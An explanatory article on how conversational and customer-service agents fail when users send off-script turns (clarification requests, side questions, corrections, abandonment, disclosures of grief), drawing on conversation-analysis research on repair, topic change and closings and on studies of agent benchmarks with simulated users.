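# How conversational agents fail when users go off script

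## What does it mean for a user to go off script?

A conversational agent is a computer program that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Airlines, banks and shops use them to serve customers, and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can discuss almost anything. Each agent has a script, the course of conversation that its makers built or instructed it to follow. They may write the script as rules or as a prompt in plain English, and some of it may come from training. Users cannot see the script and often depart from it. An off-script turn is a user's message that does not fit the script at that point in the conversation.

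Suppose an airline's agent has found a customer an outbound flight and asks, "What date would you like to fly back?" A date would fit. The customer sends one of these replies instead:

- (A) "Sorry, what?" The customer signals trouble with the question without saying where it lies. An agent that can only follow its script finds no date in the message and repeats the question word for word.
- (B) "Do you allow cats in the cabin?" This is a question on another subject. The agent ignores it and asks for the date again, or matches it to the nearest subject it has, perhaps baggage fees.
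- (C) "No, I said Leeds, not Leipzig." The customer corrects a misunderstanding from earlier in the conversation. The agent has already moved past the destination, so it rejects the message as an invalid date and keeps Leipzig in the booking.
- (D) "Forget it." The customer gives up on the booking and perhaps on the conversation. The agent asks for the date again.
- (E) "I can't do this. My father has just died." The customer discloses something that makes the question out of place. The agent asks for the date again, or takes "I can't do this" for a cancellation and requests a booking number.

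### Where the script sits

Many customer-service chatbots match each message to a fixed list of intents, which are things the user may want done, such as checking a balance. As Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) describe in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, the developer draws up the list, collects sample messages for each intent (a hundred apiece in their data) and trains a classifier, a program that assigns every new message to one of the intents. The intent determines what the chatbot does next. A message that matches nothing on the list should trigger a fallback reply, which asks the user to try again or explains what the chatbot can do. The chatbot's script, which a developer can read, is the list of intents together with the rules on which question follows which.

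A language-model assistant has no such list. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, and further training turns it into an assistant that responds to requests. Developers steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Its script therefore consists partly of that prompt and partly of habits from training, such as treating every message as a request to fulfil.

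Task agents are language models with tools, which let them look things up and change records on the user's behalf. A well-known example is the airline agent in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents for an invented airline and an invented shop. The agent has tools for searching flights and for booking, changing and cancelling reservations. It is also given a written policy several pages long, with rules on checked bags, refunds, travel insurance and the number of gift cards a customer may use in one booking. The policy doesn't cover pets or bereavement.

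Even here the written policy is only part of the script. Yao and colleagues deleted it from the prompt and reran the tests with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's strongest model. The success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline tasks, which have complicated rules, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop tasks. They concluded that the model had mostly been using the shop's tools by common sense, so it had learned much of what it did there in training.

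*DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello et al., 2026) models the intended logic of all these agents as a tuple W = (S, A, δ, O). S is the set of states a conversation can be in, A is the set of actions the agent can take, and O is its objective. The function δ: S × U → S takes the current state and the user's input, drawn from U, and returns the next state. Burdisso et al. note that most systems leave these parts implicit in instructions, business processes or conversational norms. In this notation, an off-script turn is an input for which δ gives no sensible next state from the current state.

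An agent can cause a user to go off script by departing from its own procedure. In one example from research on such departures, an agent arranging a visit to an apartment skips a step and announces that it has booked the viewing, and the user replies, "What?! Which one?!"

### Why a question makes an answer expected

Conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, gives a more exact account of what "fits" means. Its basic unit is the turn, one speaker's contribution before another takes over. In a text chat, a turn is usually one message. Schegloff and Sacks's *Opening up Closings* defines an adjacency pair as two turns by different speakers, one directly after the other and in a fixed order, where the first determines what type the second should be. A question and its answer are one such pair, and an offer and its acceptance or refusal are another. Under the paper's rule, a speaker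 who has produced a recognisable first part should stop, and the other speaker should supply the matching second part.

Schegloff, in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*, calls this kind of expectation, which differs from a forecast, conditional relevance. Given the first item, the second is "expectable", and if it does not come it is "officially absent". Many things go unsaid after the question about the return flight, but only the date counts as missing. People act on such absences. Eilittä and Vatanen (2025), in *Adjacency pair*, an encyclopedia entry, cite a recording in which a child calls "daddy" three times and touches his father's neck before the father answers.

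The answer need not come at once, though. In an example of Schegloff's, one person asks whether the other has seen Jim yet. The other asks whether Jim is in town, learns that he arrived yesterday, and only then says no. The first question stays open until that answer. Strictly speaking, as Eilittä and Vatanen note, a request for clarification is not the second part that the question called for, yet nobody hears it as a refusal to answer. Reply (A) works like this, and (B) may too if the customer's plans depend on the cat.

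So the airline's agent is right to expect a date, but wrong to treat a date as the only possible reply. Reply (C) addresses a mistake made before the question. People handle both (A) and (C) through repair, the practices they use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Replies (D) and (E) remove the reason for asking. In those cases the agent should stand down, meaning it stops pursuing its task, says so, and leaves the next move to the user or another person.

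### Off-script, out-of-scope and out-of-distribution

Two other terms in the research literature sound like synonyms for off-script. An out-of-scope request is for something the agent was not built to do. Larson and colleagues use the term for messages that users may reasonably send but that match none of the supported intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Whether a request is in scope depends on the agent's abilities and does not change during a conversation.

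An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data that developers used to train or test the system. The idea comes from machine learning in general. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

A turn can be any one of these without the others. If the agent asks for a return date and the customer replies "How many bags can I check?", the turn is off script, but the *τ-bench* airline agent has the baggage rules in its policy, and customers often ask about bags. *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (2022) gives an opposite example, a customer who wants a flight from Miami to "Puffville". The turn is out of distribution because no training data contain that place, but it is otherwise ordinary. The word appears where a destination belongs, so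 an agent can work out from context what it is.

The same work describes a customer who asks about frequent flyer miles when the agent can only make or change reservations. The request is out of scope, but it is on script if it is the customer's first message, in reply to "How can I help?", because that question invites any request. It is also out of distribution for a small classifier trained on reservation requests. It is not out of distribution for a large language model, whose training text mentions frequent flyer miles many times, but the model still has no tool for handling them.

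Usage varies in the literature. *GOLD* (2021) uses "out-of-scope" as an umbrella term for both inputs unlike the training data and "dialogue breakdowns", where an ordinary utterance does not suit the current state of the dialogue. The second case is close to what off-script means. "Forget it" is a good example, since its wording is ordinary and only its position in the dialogue makes it a problem. Researchers are still working on the narrower question of scope, and *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) calls detecting out-of-scope messages "a key challenge".

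How often a turn appears in test data is a poor guide to how often it occurs in conversation. Larson and colleagues compared eight collections of short messages in 2019, and only their own contained any out-of-scope messages (1,200 of 23,700). Trouble is much more common when people talk to each other. They start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, according to a 2015 study cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026). This rate does not apply directly to agents, because people start repairs less often when they know they are talking to a machine.

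Users often go off script in logs of their work with agents. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users explicitly signalled an error in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user turn, based on a list of correcting words. Most tests assume a user who writes clearly and is right about the cause of the problem. *UserSWE* (2026) examined 13,530 sessions with coding agents and found that users fit this description at the start of 19.03% of sessions, and for five turns in a row on the same issue in only 0.72%.

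### Simulated users

The tests assume such a user partly because they seldom involve a real person. In most interactive tests of agents, a second language model plays the customer. In Yao and colleagues' version, a hidden instruction gives this simulated customer a name, a goal and some preferences. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the agent's tool use, writes one message at a time, and ends the exchange with a stop signal. A program then compares the shop's or airline's database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the required information.

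Simulating users is cheap (the simulated customer cost 23 cents per shop task in 2024), and according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), it reduces reliance on sensitive data from real users. Researchers can also run the same scenario many times, with the wording varying from run to run, to measure how consistently an agent succeeds.

The scoring, however, favours customers who stay on script. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until it allowed a single outcome, which doesn't suit a customer whose purpose changes halfway through. One of their instructions describes a woman who wants to return a water bottle and is "in debt and sad today". Her sadness may affect her messages, but the score depends on the return and two sums of money. Later tests build cooperation into the prompt. The *ToolTurns* (2026) prompt calls for a "natural, helpful user response", and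 *WRIT* (2026) lets its simulated users make irrelevant asides but defines these as harmless remarks that need no answer. In a real conversation, the question about the cat might look like such an aside, but the answer could still decide whether the customer flies.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 *τ-bench* tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users facing the same agent. Short turns made up 29.0% of the people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, while polite turns made up 15.3% of the people's and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The people were paid volunteers acting out a written brief, so customers with problems of their own may well go further off script.

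Some researchers now simulate difficult customers. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates four behaviours drawn from marketing research and chat logs: asking for services the agent cannot provide, chatting about unrelated things, losing patience, and sending incomplete messages. Extra checks stop the simulated customer from leaving before it has conveyed everything the agent needs. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), the customer can leave dissatisfied, and the agent then fails the task unless it has already finished it. Scores in that test depend heavily on which language model plays the customer. The model GLM-5.3 succeeded on all three attempts at 66.5% of tasks with one language model playing the customer and at 31.7% with another.

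Reply (D) fits a test of this sort, but reply (E) still doesn't, because Singh and colleagues vary the customer's emotion, including sorrow, while keeping the task fixed, so even a grieving customer still wants the flight.

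## How do people repair a turn that does not fit?

A human clerk who asks for a return date and hears "Sorry, what?" knows at once to repair the question, not wait for a date. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) give the standard account of repair in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, based on recordings of everyday talk. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because much of what they found involved no mistake. A speaker who stops to search for a name is repairing, and so is one who breaks off after "the bell r-" and starts again with "the doorbell rang". But some real errors pass without comment. A saleswoman in their data says of two perfumes, "the newest fragrances, uh that is a very good value", and her customer just says "Uh huh".

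They use the term "trouble source" for the piece of talk that a repair deals with, and they conclude that any piece of talk can become one. The customer may need the airline clerk's question about the return date repaired even if it is clear, polite and well timed.

### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

Starting a repair and completing it are separate steps, and either the speaker or the listener can do each one. Often the speaker does both, as when someone mentions people who left "this year" and adds "I mean this quarter". The listener may start a repair that the speaker finishes, as when Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan answers, "Well, he was." A speaker who can't think of Watts's first name starts a repair, and the listener finishes it with "Dan Watts". Occasionally the listener does both, replacing "playing around" with "fooling around".

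Repairs can also fail. In one case, Roger says that something is kind of weird and asks Ken what he thinks. After two seconds, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger says "Forget it", which is also what the airline customer replied (D).

The person whose words caused the problem gets the first chances to fix it, during the turn and just after it. The listener can start a repair in the next turn, and the original speaker gets another chance in the turn after that. Nearly all repairs start within these three turns. Listeners also hold back to let the speaker go first. When Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten" in a children's game of tag, Susan waits until he reaches ten before asking, "Eleven? Eight, nine, ten?" Listeners often leave a short silence, which gives the speaker time to notice the problem.

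When listeners do speak up, they usually point to the trouble and let the speaker fix it, even if they know the answer. Ken says that someone likes "that waiter over there", Al says "Waiter?", and Ken says, "Waitress, sorry." Schegloff and colleagues call this the preference for self-correction, using "preference" for a regular feature of conversation, regardless of what the speakers want.

They argue that outright correction is rare because a listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to reply, and should do so. A confident correction in place of a reply therefore sounds like disagreement. Listeners who do correct tend to soften it, with "You mean narrow?" or "Quail, I think". A clerk who suspects that a customer has named the wrong month will normally ask "June?" and let the customer correct it. Outright correction seems to be less rare when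 adults talk to children, and perhaps to anyone still learning to do something, though their data on this were limited.

### How listeners point to the trouble

The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes comes from Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. They filmed informal conversations among families and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Icelandic and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases in which the listener started the repair. Their count leaves out repairs that speakers start on their own talk, which are more common, according to Schegloff and colleagues.

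A repair initiator is the signal that starts a repair. Three kinds made up 92% of cases on average, and all three occurred in each of the 12 languages studied. One of them, the open repair initiator, does not show where the trouble lies.

| Type of initiator | Example | Usual response | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeat the turn | 3.7 |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Repeat or clarify one part | 10.4 |
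| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | Confirm | 13.0 |

People tend to make their requests for repair as specific as they can, even though an open request such as "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort and leaves the other speaker to do the work. The estimated chance of an open request was 39% in undisturbed conditions, 78% if there had been noise during the turn, and 76% if the listener had been busy with something else. It was only 9% when the turn was an answer to a question, as answers are easier to anticipate and so easier to take in.

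People also become more specific if the first attempt fails. In an example from Schegloff and colleagues, a speaker mentions a cousin who "teaches there". The listener asks "Where?", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?", and so learns that the cousin teaches at a university in Columbia. Repairs of this kind were short in the 12 languages, where the initiator and the response together were on average about as long as the turn they repaired.

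A customer who had missed only one word of the clerk's question would probably have asked about that word, so a bare "Sorry, what?" suggests that the customer was distracted, missed most of the question, or did not understand it at all.

### When the words are clear and the turn still makes no sense

Noise and distraction can't explain every open initiator. Drew (1997), in *'Open' class repair initiators in response to sequential sources of troubles*, looked for causes in the conversation itself. He collected cases of "pardon?", "sorry?" and "what?" from recorded telephone calls and studied what had happened just before each one. He concentrated on cases where the other speaker seemed to have changed the subject abruptly, and on cases where the other speaker's response seemed not to suit what it was responding to, or even seemed unfriendly.

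An exchange printed by Schegloff and colleagues resembles the second setting. Speaker A was going to suggest that B come over and talk that evening. B says that by "talk" A means "get drunk", and A says, "What?" B replies, "It's Saturday." This reply gives a reason for the remark and would not help someone who had missed the words, so B evidently took "What?" as a question about why B had made the remark.

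Drew argues that understanding a turn includes seeing how it follows from the turns before it. A listener can catch every word and still not see the connection. When this happens, people stop and ask the speaker about the turn instead of carrying on as if it had fitted, and the speaker can then explain the connection. Drew adds that this kind of trouble can raise the question of whether the two speakers are on the same side, and so lead to conflict. The two settings he describes show that a turn that does not fit can prompt an open initiator, but not what share of open initiators such turns account for.

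Kendrick (2015) analysed 227 repairs from 411 minutes of British and American video in *Other-initiated repair in English*, and notes that open initiators such as "what?" leave the speaker whose turn caused the trouble to work out which kind of trouble it is. A clerk can use them too. If a customer asks about cats in the middle of a booking, the clerk might say "Sorry?", as in reply (B), and learn that the customer won't travel without the cat.

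### How a reply exposes a misunderstanding

Listeners often misunderstand a turn without noticing. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, explains how speakers catch these misunderstandings. Each reply also shows how its speaker understood the previous turn. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" has taken the turn as finished, as a question about how they are, and as one that needs no long answer. The first speaker can compare this understanding with what they meant. If the two match, they both carry on without remarking on it.

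If the reply shows that the listener misunderstood, the first speaker can correct this in the next turn, which is called third-position repair. The misunderstood turn, or trouble source, is in first position, the reply that reveals the misunderstanding is in second, and the repair is in third. At a civil defence headquarters during a hurricane, a press officer named Annie asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She says she doesn't mean the shelters, "I mean on the roads", and he says "Oh!"

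Schegloff breaks these repairs into four parts, though few have all of them:

- An opening, usually "No", warns the listener that a repair is coming.
- An acceptance, such as "that's okay", appears almost only when the listener has mistaken the first turn for a complaint and responded with an apology or excuse.
- A rejection names the wrong understanding ("I don't mean on the shelters").
- The repair itself restates or explains the first turn, typically after "I mean".

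The parts of a repair nearly always come in this order, and speakers will break off in mid-sentence to insert one they have skipped. When they change the order, they have good reason. Kathy teases her guests about dressing up to see her, and Reuben asks if she doesn't recognise his uniform. She replies, "Yes. No, I meant Frieda". She answers his question first because an opening "No" would have sounded like her answer to it. A program that treats every "No" as a negative answer will misread many corrections.

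Schegloff calls this position "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity", or shared understanding, in conversation. Misunderstandings that get past it are hard to catch, and he found only a handful of repairs in fourth position, where the person who misunderstood realises the mistake. In one, a civil defence director telephones the manager of a truck yard at home and asks for Phil. The manager's son, also called Phil, says yes. The director asks whether there have been any requests for trucks, and the boy says, "Oh you want my daddy." Because the question made no sense for him, he realised that he had misunderstood the start of the call. Similarly, an odd turn from a customer may mean that the clerk got something wrong several turns earlier.

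A fire dispatcher's call shows how this works in a service setting. The dispatcher asks for the house number, and the caller answers, "No phone." The answer doesn't fit, so the dispatcher uses an open initiator, "Sir?", and the caller says, "No phone at all." The caller has plainly taken the question to be about a telephone. The dispatcher corrects this with a third-position repair, "No I mean the uh house number", and the caller gives the number.

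### How a clerk would handle replies (A) and (C)

In (A), the clerk asks, "What date would you like to fly back?" and the customer says, "Sorry, what?" The clerk has to repair the question before expecting an answer, and the right repair depends on the likely cause of the trouble.

If the phone line is bad, the clerk can just repeat the question, though people often change the wording slightly. In Kendrick's recordings, one speaker asks "Josh, were you drunk last night?" and drops the name when repeating it after "What?" Another asks "Are you playing?" and, after "Huh?", says "Are you playing footy?" If the customer was in the middle of asking about the fare, the change of subject may be the problem. The clerk then explains how the question relates to the fare: "I need your return date to work out the total. When are you coming back?"

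If the customer is still lost, the clerk should change the words. In another of Kendrick's recordings, James asks his housemates when they will be ready "to do the boost". Ben asks what a boost is, and James repeats, "Do the boost." Ben says he doesn't understand. James then rephrases it as "Leave", and Ben can answer. James was being obscure for fun, but a chatbot that repeats its question word for word leaves the user as stuck as Ben was before James rephrased.

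Eventually the customer gives a date or says, "I'm not coming back, I only want a single." In the second case, the question was based on the wrong assumption that the customer wanted a return ticket, so repeating it would not have produced a date.

For (C), suppose the customer asked to go to Leeds and the clerk said, "There's a seat to Leipzig at 9.40. What date would you like to fly back?" The customer's request is in first position. The clerk's offer is in second position and shows how the clerk understood the request. The customer's correction, "No, I said Leeds, not Leipzig", is in third position. "No" can't be an answer here, because the clerk asked for a date. "I said Leeds" restores the original request, and "not Leipzig" identifies the misunderstanding.

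The clerk drops the question about the date and answers the first request again: "Oh, Leeds, sorry. There's one at eleven." Zebrach did much the same at the civil defence headquarters. After "Oh!" and eight seconds of silence, he checked that Annie wanted to know which roads were closed, then began to name them. The clerk has to discard the Leipzig flight, its times and its fare because they are for the wrong city. The clerk can then return to the date, which the customer still has to give.

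The correction may come much later than the third turn. Schegloff found that speakers make these repairs just after the turn that reveals the misunderstanding. In one call to a radio programme about juvenile crime, a teenager used "rob" to mean vandalism. He explained this a page and a half of transcript later, because only then did the host mention a "kid who robs a store". If a clerk never says "Leipzig" aloud, the customer has nothing to correct. Reading the booking back before taking payment gives the customer a last chance to correct it.

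### Typed messages and talk with machines

Most of this evidence comes from spoken conversation, often between people who know each other well. Dingemanse and colleagues offer their figures as a baseline for studying other settings. The fire and civil defence calls are closer to customer service, but they are also conversations between people.

Typing removes some of the means speakers use to repair a misunderstanding. In speech, according to Kendrick, "what?" with a rising tone is an open initiator, while "what" with a falling tone asks what a word such as "that" refers to. In a text chat, only a question mark distinguishes the two, and people may leave it out. The reader also can't leave a short silence for the writer to notice an error, because the message arrives finished. Abbaschian claims more generally that every step away from face-to-face conversation removes some of the means of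 repair.

People also repair less with machines than with other people. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people converse with Cleverbot, a chatbot that imitates human conversation. Some read its replies on a screen, while others heard them from a person who repeated the chatbot's words from an earpiece. In each group, some knew that a program was producing the words and some did not. Participants were less likely to start a repair when they read the replies on a screen, and also when they knew that the words were a machine's. They made the most effort when they faced a person and believed the words were that person's own.

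The effect of the screen itself is less certain. LSE's *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, a summary from the university where the two worked, reports that only the belief about who was speaking made a difference, but the article's abstract reports effects of both the belief and the screen. These effects are also hard to separate, because a screen can make people realize they are talking to a program. Corti (2015), in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, describes a related experiment in which nobody was told about the chatbot. Of the 21 people who read its words on a screen, 14 said afterwards that they thought they had been talking to a program, compared with 3 of the 20 who heard the words from a person.

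Less repair is a problem for the agent because ordinary language depends on repair. Schegloff argues in *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition* that words and sentences can be ambiguous because listeners can always ask and speakers can always correct. A customer who types "the morning one" relies on this. If the agent picks the wrong flight and the customer lets it pass, the agent has no sign that anything went wrong. An uncorrected reply is fairly good evidence of understanding between people, but weaker evidence when the listener is a machine.

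The experiment may exaggerate the difference for customer service, since participants lost nothing by letting Cleverbot's odd remarks go. A customer with a ticket to the wrong city has reason to object, and users in the logs described earlier often signaled errors.

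## How do people change the subject and end a conversation?

A customer who answers the clerk's question about a return date with "Do you allow cats in the cabin?" (B) or "Forget it" (D) may have understood the question well, in which case there is nothing to repair. The first reply raises another subject. The second ends something, but the clerk can't yet tell what.

### Drifting from one subject to the next

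Harvey Sacks distinguished two ways of changing the subject, according to *Topic Organization* (1985). In stepwise movement, one topic flows into another. In boundaried movement, people close one topic and then start a new one. In a lecture quoted in Yang's *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation* (2019), Sacks said that the stepwise way was generally the best. The speaker links a different topic to what people have just been talking about.

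Jefferson (1984), in *On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters*, worked out how this happens when one person has been describing a trouble and the conversation ends up on something cheerful. She found five steps:

1. The person with the trouble sums it up.
2. That person moves to a side matter connected with it.
3. The listener takes up the side matter, and it becomes the subject for a while.
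4. The listener makes a remark that fits the side matter but could also lead somewhere else.
5. The two of them are now talking about something new.

Yang found much the same steps in telephone calls about ordinary subjects, though the two speakers divided them differently. In one call, a mother tells her daughter Lesley about a hailstorm and sums up: "Terrible weather for this time of the year." Lesley says that the flowers are not coming out, and they compare daffodils and crocuses. Lesley then says she has been pruning her roses and has run out of manure, but Mark can mix some more when he comes home tomorrow. This remark is still about gardening, but it also makes Mark a possible topic. Her mother asks when he is coming, and without either of them announcing a change of subject, they are soon talking about the nuisance of getting up in the small hours for a journey. Yang's three extracts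 show how people drift between topics, but they are too few to show how often people do it this way.

The link between two topics may depend on what the people are doing. *Topic*, an encyclopedia entry (Olguín, 2026), reprints an exchange from Sacks in which someone who wants to rent an apartment says, "I have a fourteen year old son," and the landlord says that's all right. The applicant adds, "I also have a dog," and the landlord says, "Oh, I'm sorry." A son and a dog have little in common, but a landlord might object to either. A cat and a return date are connected in a similar way for a customer who won't fly without the cat.

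### Starting a new subject openly

People also start topics with no link to what came before. According to Olguín, they typically do so after the opening of a conversation, when it may be about to end, or when they have just shut down a topic. Button and Casey first studied questions such as "What's new?", which let the other person choose the topic. In *Topic Nomination and Topic Pursuit* (1985), they studied how speakers put forward a particular topic. A speaker can do this by asking about a piece of the other person's news or by announcing some of their own.

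Such an opening only proposes a topic. In a call that Olguín analyses, a daughter tells her mother that her father thought her baby, Macarena, had completely changed. The mother says, "Oh really?", which invites more, but the daughter only confirms it. The baby becomes the topic when the mother then asks what he said and whether he thinks the baby has got bigger.

Yang describes a related device from Schegloff's later work, the topic proffer, which is usually a yes-or-no question about something that concerns the other person. Refusals normally make a conversation longer than acceptances do, because someone whose request is turned down may try again. Topic proffers have the opposite effect, because accepting one means talking about the subject and declining it lets the subject drop. If a clerk asks, "Are you going on holiday?" and the customer types only "yes", the customer has answered the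 question but has probably declined the topic.

Speakers often use phrases such as "by the way" to warn the listener that a turn is out of place. Schegloff and Sacks call these phrases misplacement markers. When listeners hear one, they know not to rely on the turn's position to work out what it means. Strangers who have been talking on a plane for an hour may say, "By the way, my name is ...", since introductions belong at the beginning. The phrase can also come between a question and its answer, which is where the customer asks about cats.

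A caller to a radio programme uses "by the way" near the end of a conversation. She has asked what something costs, heard that it is about 25 dollars, and thanked the host, who says, "Okay dear." Then she says, "Oh by the way", and tells him that she likes the new programming. Stress can also signal a new subject. A woman who has just arranged a visit says, "I *did* want to tell you", and then reports a death. The stress on "did" implies a contrast with what she has already said, so the listener can tell that something new is coming.

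The customer's message about cats has no such marker. A listener who has just asked for a date will first try to hear the next turn as an answer, or as a step towards one. If that fails, the listener may well say "Sorry?", since Drew found that an abrupt change of subject is one cause of such open repair initiators.

### Why a new subject need not end the business

Schegloff, in *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of "Coherence" in Talk-in-Interaction*, gives several reasons to be cautious about treating a change of topic as a change in what people are doing. It is hard to say what the topic of even a single sentence is, and harder for a long stretch of talk in which people shift the subject little by little. An analyst may be able to tell that one remark is on the same topic as the last without being able to name the topic. Speakers sometimes name it themselves, but usually to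 achieve something else, such as inviting a newcomer to join in. Most importantly, focusing on what people are talking about can hide what they are doing, such as requesting, refusing or complaining.

His example is a telephone call between two teenagers, Bonnie and Jim. Bonnie asks to borrow Jim's gun, meaning a BB gun. A request is the first part of an adjacency pair, so it calls for Jim to agree or refuse. He does neither for 80 lines of transcript. He asks which gun she means and why she wants it, and she explains that she is doing a pantomime in her drama class to a record called "Annie Get Your Gun". He asks whether she will perform in front of the whole school, whether she is a good actress, and how she came to play Annie. She is explaining that everyone in the class has to do a pantomime when he says, "Yeah, you can use it."

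Jim's answer makes no sense as a reply to the lines just before it, which were about a drama class. Bonnie still recognises it as the answer to her request and only checks that he said yes. Her request had stayed open while Jim asked questions before answering it.

A reply can also be on topic and still not fit what was just said. Earlier in the call, Jim asks why Bonnie would like "a really long one", and she replies, "You don't have a really long one." Both remarks are about the same gun, but Jim had asked for a reason, and he says, "What?" Bonnie had taken his questions and silences as signs that he was about to refuse, so she responded to the refusal she expected.

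Schegloff concludes from one call that sequences of actions can hold a conversation together while its topics change. One call is enough to show that this is possible. Yang accepts this but argues that topic still matters in its own right. For example, a topic proffer explains how people start talking about a subject but not how they keep talking about it.

Schegloff distinguishes two kinds of question that people insert before an answer. Some clear up the first turn, as when Jim asks which gun. Others settle something the answer depends on, as when he asks why Bonnie wants it. Reply (B) is the second kind if the customer needs to know about the cat before choosing a date. By asking, the customer pauses the booking without abandoning it.

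The clerk should therefore answer the question about cats and then return to the date. The clerk doesn't need to know whether the customer's plans depend on the cat. If the answer is no, a customer who was only curious will still give a date, but one who needs to bring the cat may drop the booking, and then the clerk has no reason to ask about the date again.

The clerk still has to bring the date back. Schegloff and Sacks point out that if something does not happen in the next turn, it may never happen. They mention engineering students who met their dean to air complaints but aired none. One explained, "The conversation never got around to that." Speakers can signal a return to earlier business, and Olguín gives the Dutch particle "maar" as an example. An English-speaking clerk might say, "Yes, cats can travel in the cabin. So, what date would you like to fly back?"

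### Why people can't simply stop talking

Ending a conversation raises a different problem, which is that the rules for taking turns never bring it to a close. Schegloff and Sacks derive this problem from two basic features of conversation: one person speaks at a time, and the speaker keeps changing. Whenever a speaker could be finished, someone else can be expected to speak, and the same thing happens when that person could be finished.

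If one person falls silent, the rules still apply, so people attribute the silence to whoever should have spoken. In one recording, a speaker describes a man who phoned to ask his hosts to reserve a room for him, which they did. When he asked for another for his parents, there was "a deep silence", and he added that his parents would pay for their own room. He had heard the silence as a response to his request, and probably an unfavourable one.

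If someone tries to end a conversation by going silent, the other person still sees them as taking part in it, and is likely to hear the silence as anger, brusqueness or pique. Schegloff and Sacks describe ending a conversation as a coordination problem. Both people must reach, at the same moment, a point where one finishes speaking, the other doesn't have to reply, and neither hears the silence as the other's failure to speak.

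### How two people close a conversation

The last step of the solution is an exchange of goodbyes, which is an adjacency pair. It takes two turns because one person alone can only propose to end the conversation. By answering "goodbye", the other person shows that they have understood the proposal and agree to it. After that, neither of them has to speak. If someone says "goodbye" and hangs up without leaving room for a reply, the other person will probably take it as anger.

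People can't exchange goodbyes at just any point in a conversation, because they may still have things to say, which Schegloff and Sacks call "mentionables". People often hold one back until it fits something the other person has said, partly because whatever they raise first may look like the reason for the conversation. The right moment may never arrive, and some news goes stale if it has to wait for the next conversation. An immediate goodbye would leave no chance to raise anything held back.

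People give notice before they end a conversation by using a pre-closing, a turn such as "We-ell", "O.K." or "So-oo", said with falling intonation and with nothing after it. The speaker passes, taking a turn without adding to the topic. The other person can then bring up anything without seeming to change the subject abruptly. If that person also passes, with another "O.K.", both have shown that they have nothing to add, and the closing has begun. The shortest complete version of this exchange has four turns: "O.K.", "O.K.", "Bye bye" and "Bye".

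Schegloff and Sacks call pre-closings "possible" because the offer to close may lead to much more conversation. In one 85-page transcript, the first comes on page 20. They don't regard this as a failure, because pre-closings are partly meant to let people say what they haven't yet said. People say "O.K." for many other reasons too, but it counts as a possible pre-closing when it follows the end of a topic. People often mark that end with an exchange such as "Okay?" and "Alright", or with a saying that nobody would dispute. One woman says that things always work out for the best, her friend says "Oh certainly", and within a few words they are saying goodbye.

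Other pre-closings give a reason for ending the conversation. A caller may say, "I don't want to tie up your phone," and the person who answered may say, "This is costing you a lot of money." Either can say "I gotta go," even in the middle of a topic or a sentence. The other person can still raise something else, but "I gotta go" doesn't invite them to, as "O.K." does.

The literal meaning of a turn that ends a conversation can be a poor guide to what the turn does. A man phones a woman to invite her out and learns that she is going to dinner. He tells her to get her clothes on, go and collect some of that free food, and "we'll make it some other time". She says, "Okay then Jack," and they say goodbye. She has agreed to end the call, but she hasn't promised to do what he told her.

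A conversation can continue even after the speakers say goodbye. In another call, one speaker says hello again after they have both said goodbye, and explains that she had nothing particular to say and just didn't feel like hanging up.

Calls to a business are often about one thing, and both parties may expect this from the start. The end of that topic is then the natural time to begin closing the conversation. If the person who answered tries to close and the caller doesn't go along with it, the caller may not be satisfied with the result. For example, a customer who stays on the line after the clerk says, "So that's all booked for you," probably has a question about the booking.

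### What "Forget it" might close

A pre-closing such as "O.K." comes after a topic has ended, but the customer says "Forget it" while the clerk is waiting for an answer. Like "I gotta go", it interrupts the topic, but it gives no reason for doing so. Schegloff and Sacks suggest that listeners hear anger in an abrupt ending because the speaker has not prepared for it in the usual way, and anger would explain why. The clerk may therefore suspect, perhaps rightly, that the customer is annoyed, but can't be sure from the words alone.

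They don't show what the customer is giving up, either. "It" could refer to the return date, if the customer has decided to buy a single ticket, or to the booking, if the customer still wants to ask about a refund on an earlier flight. The customer may also want to end the conversation. When Roger said "Forget it" to Ken after Ken's "Hm?", he was dropping one question.

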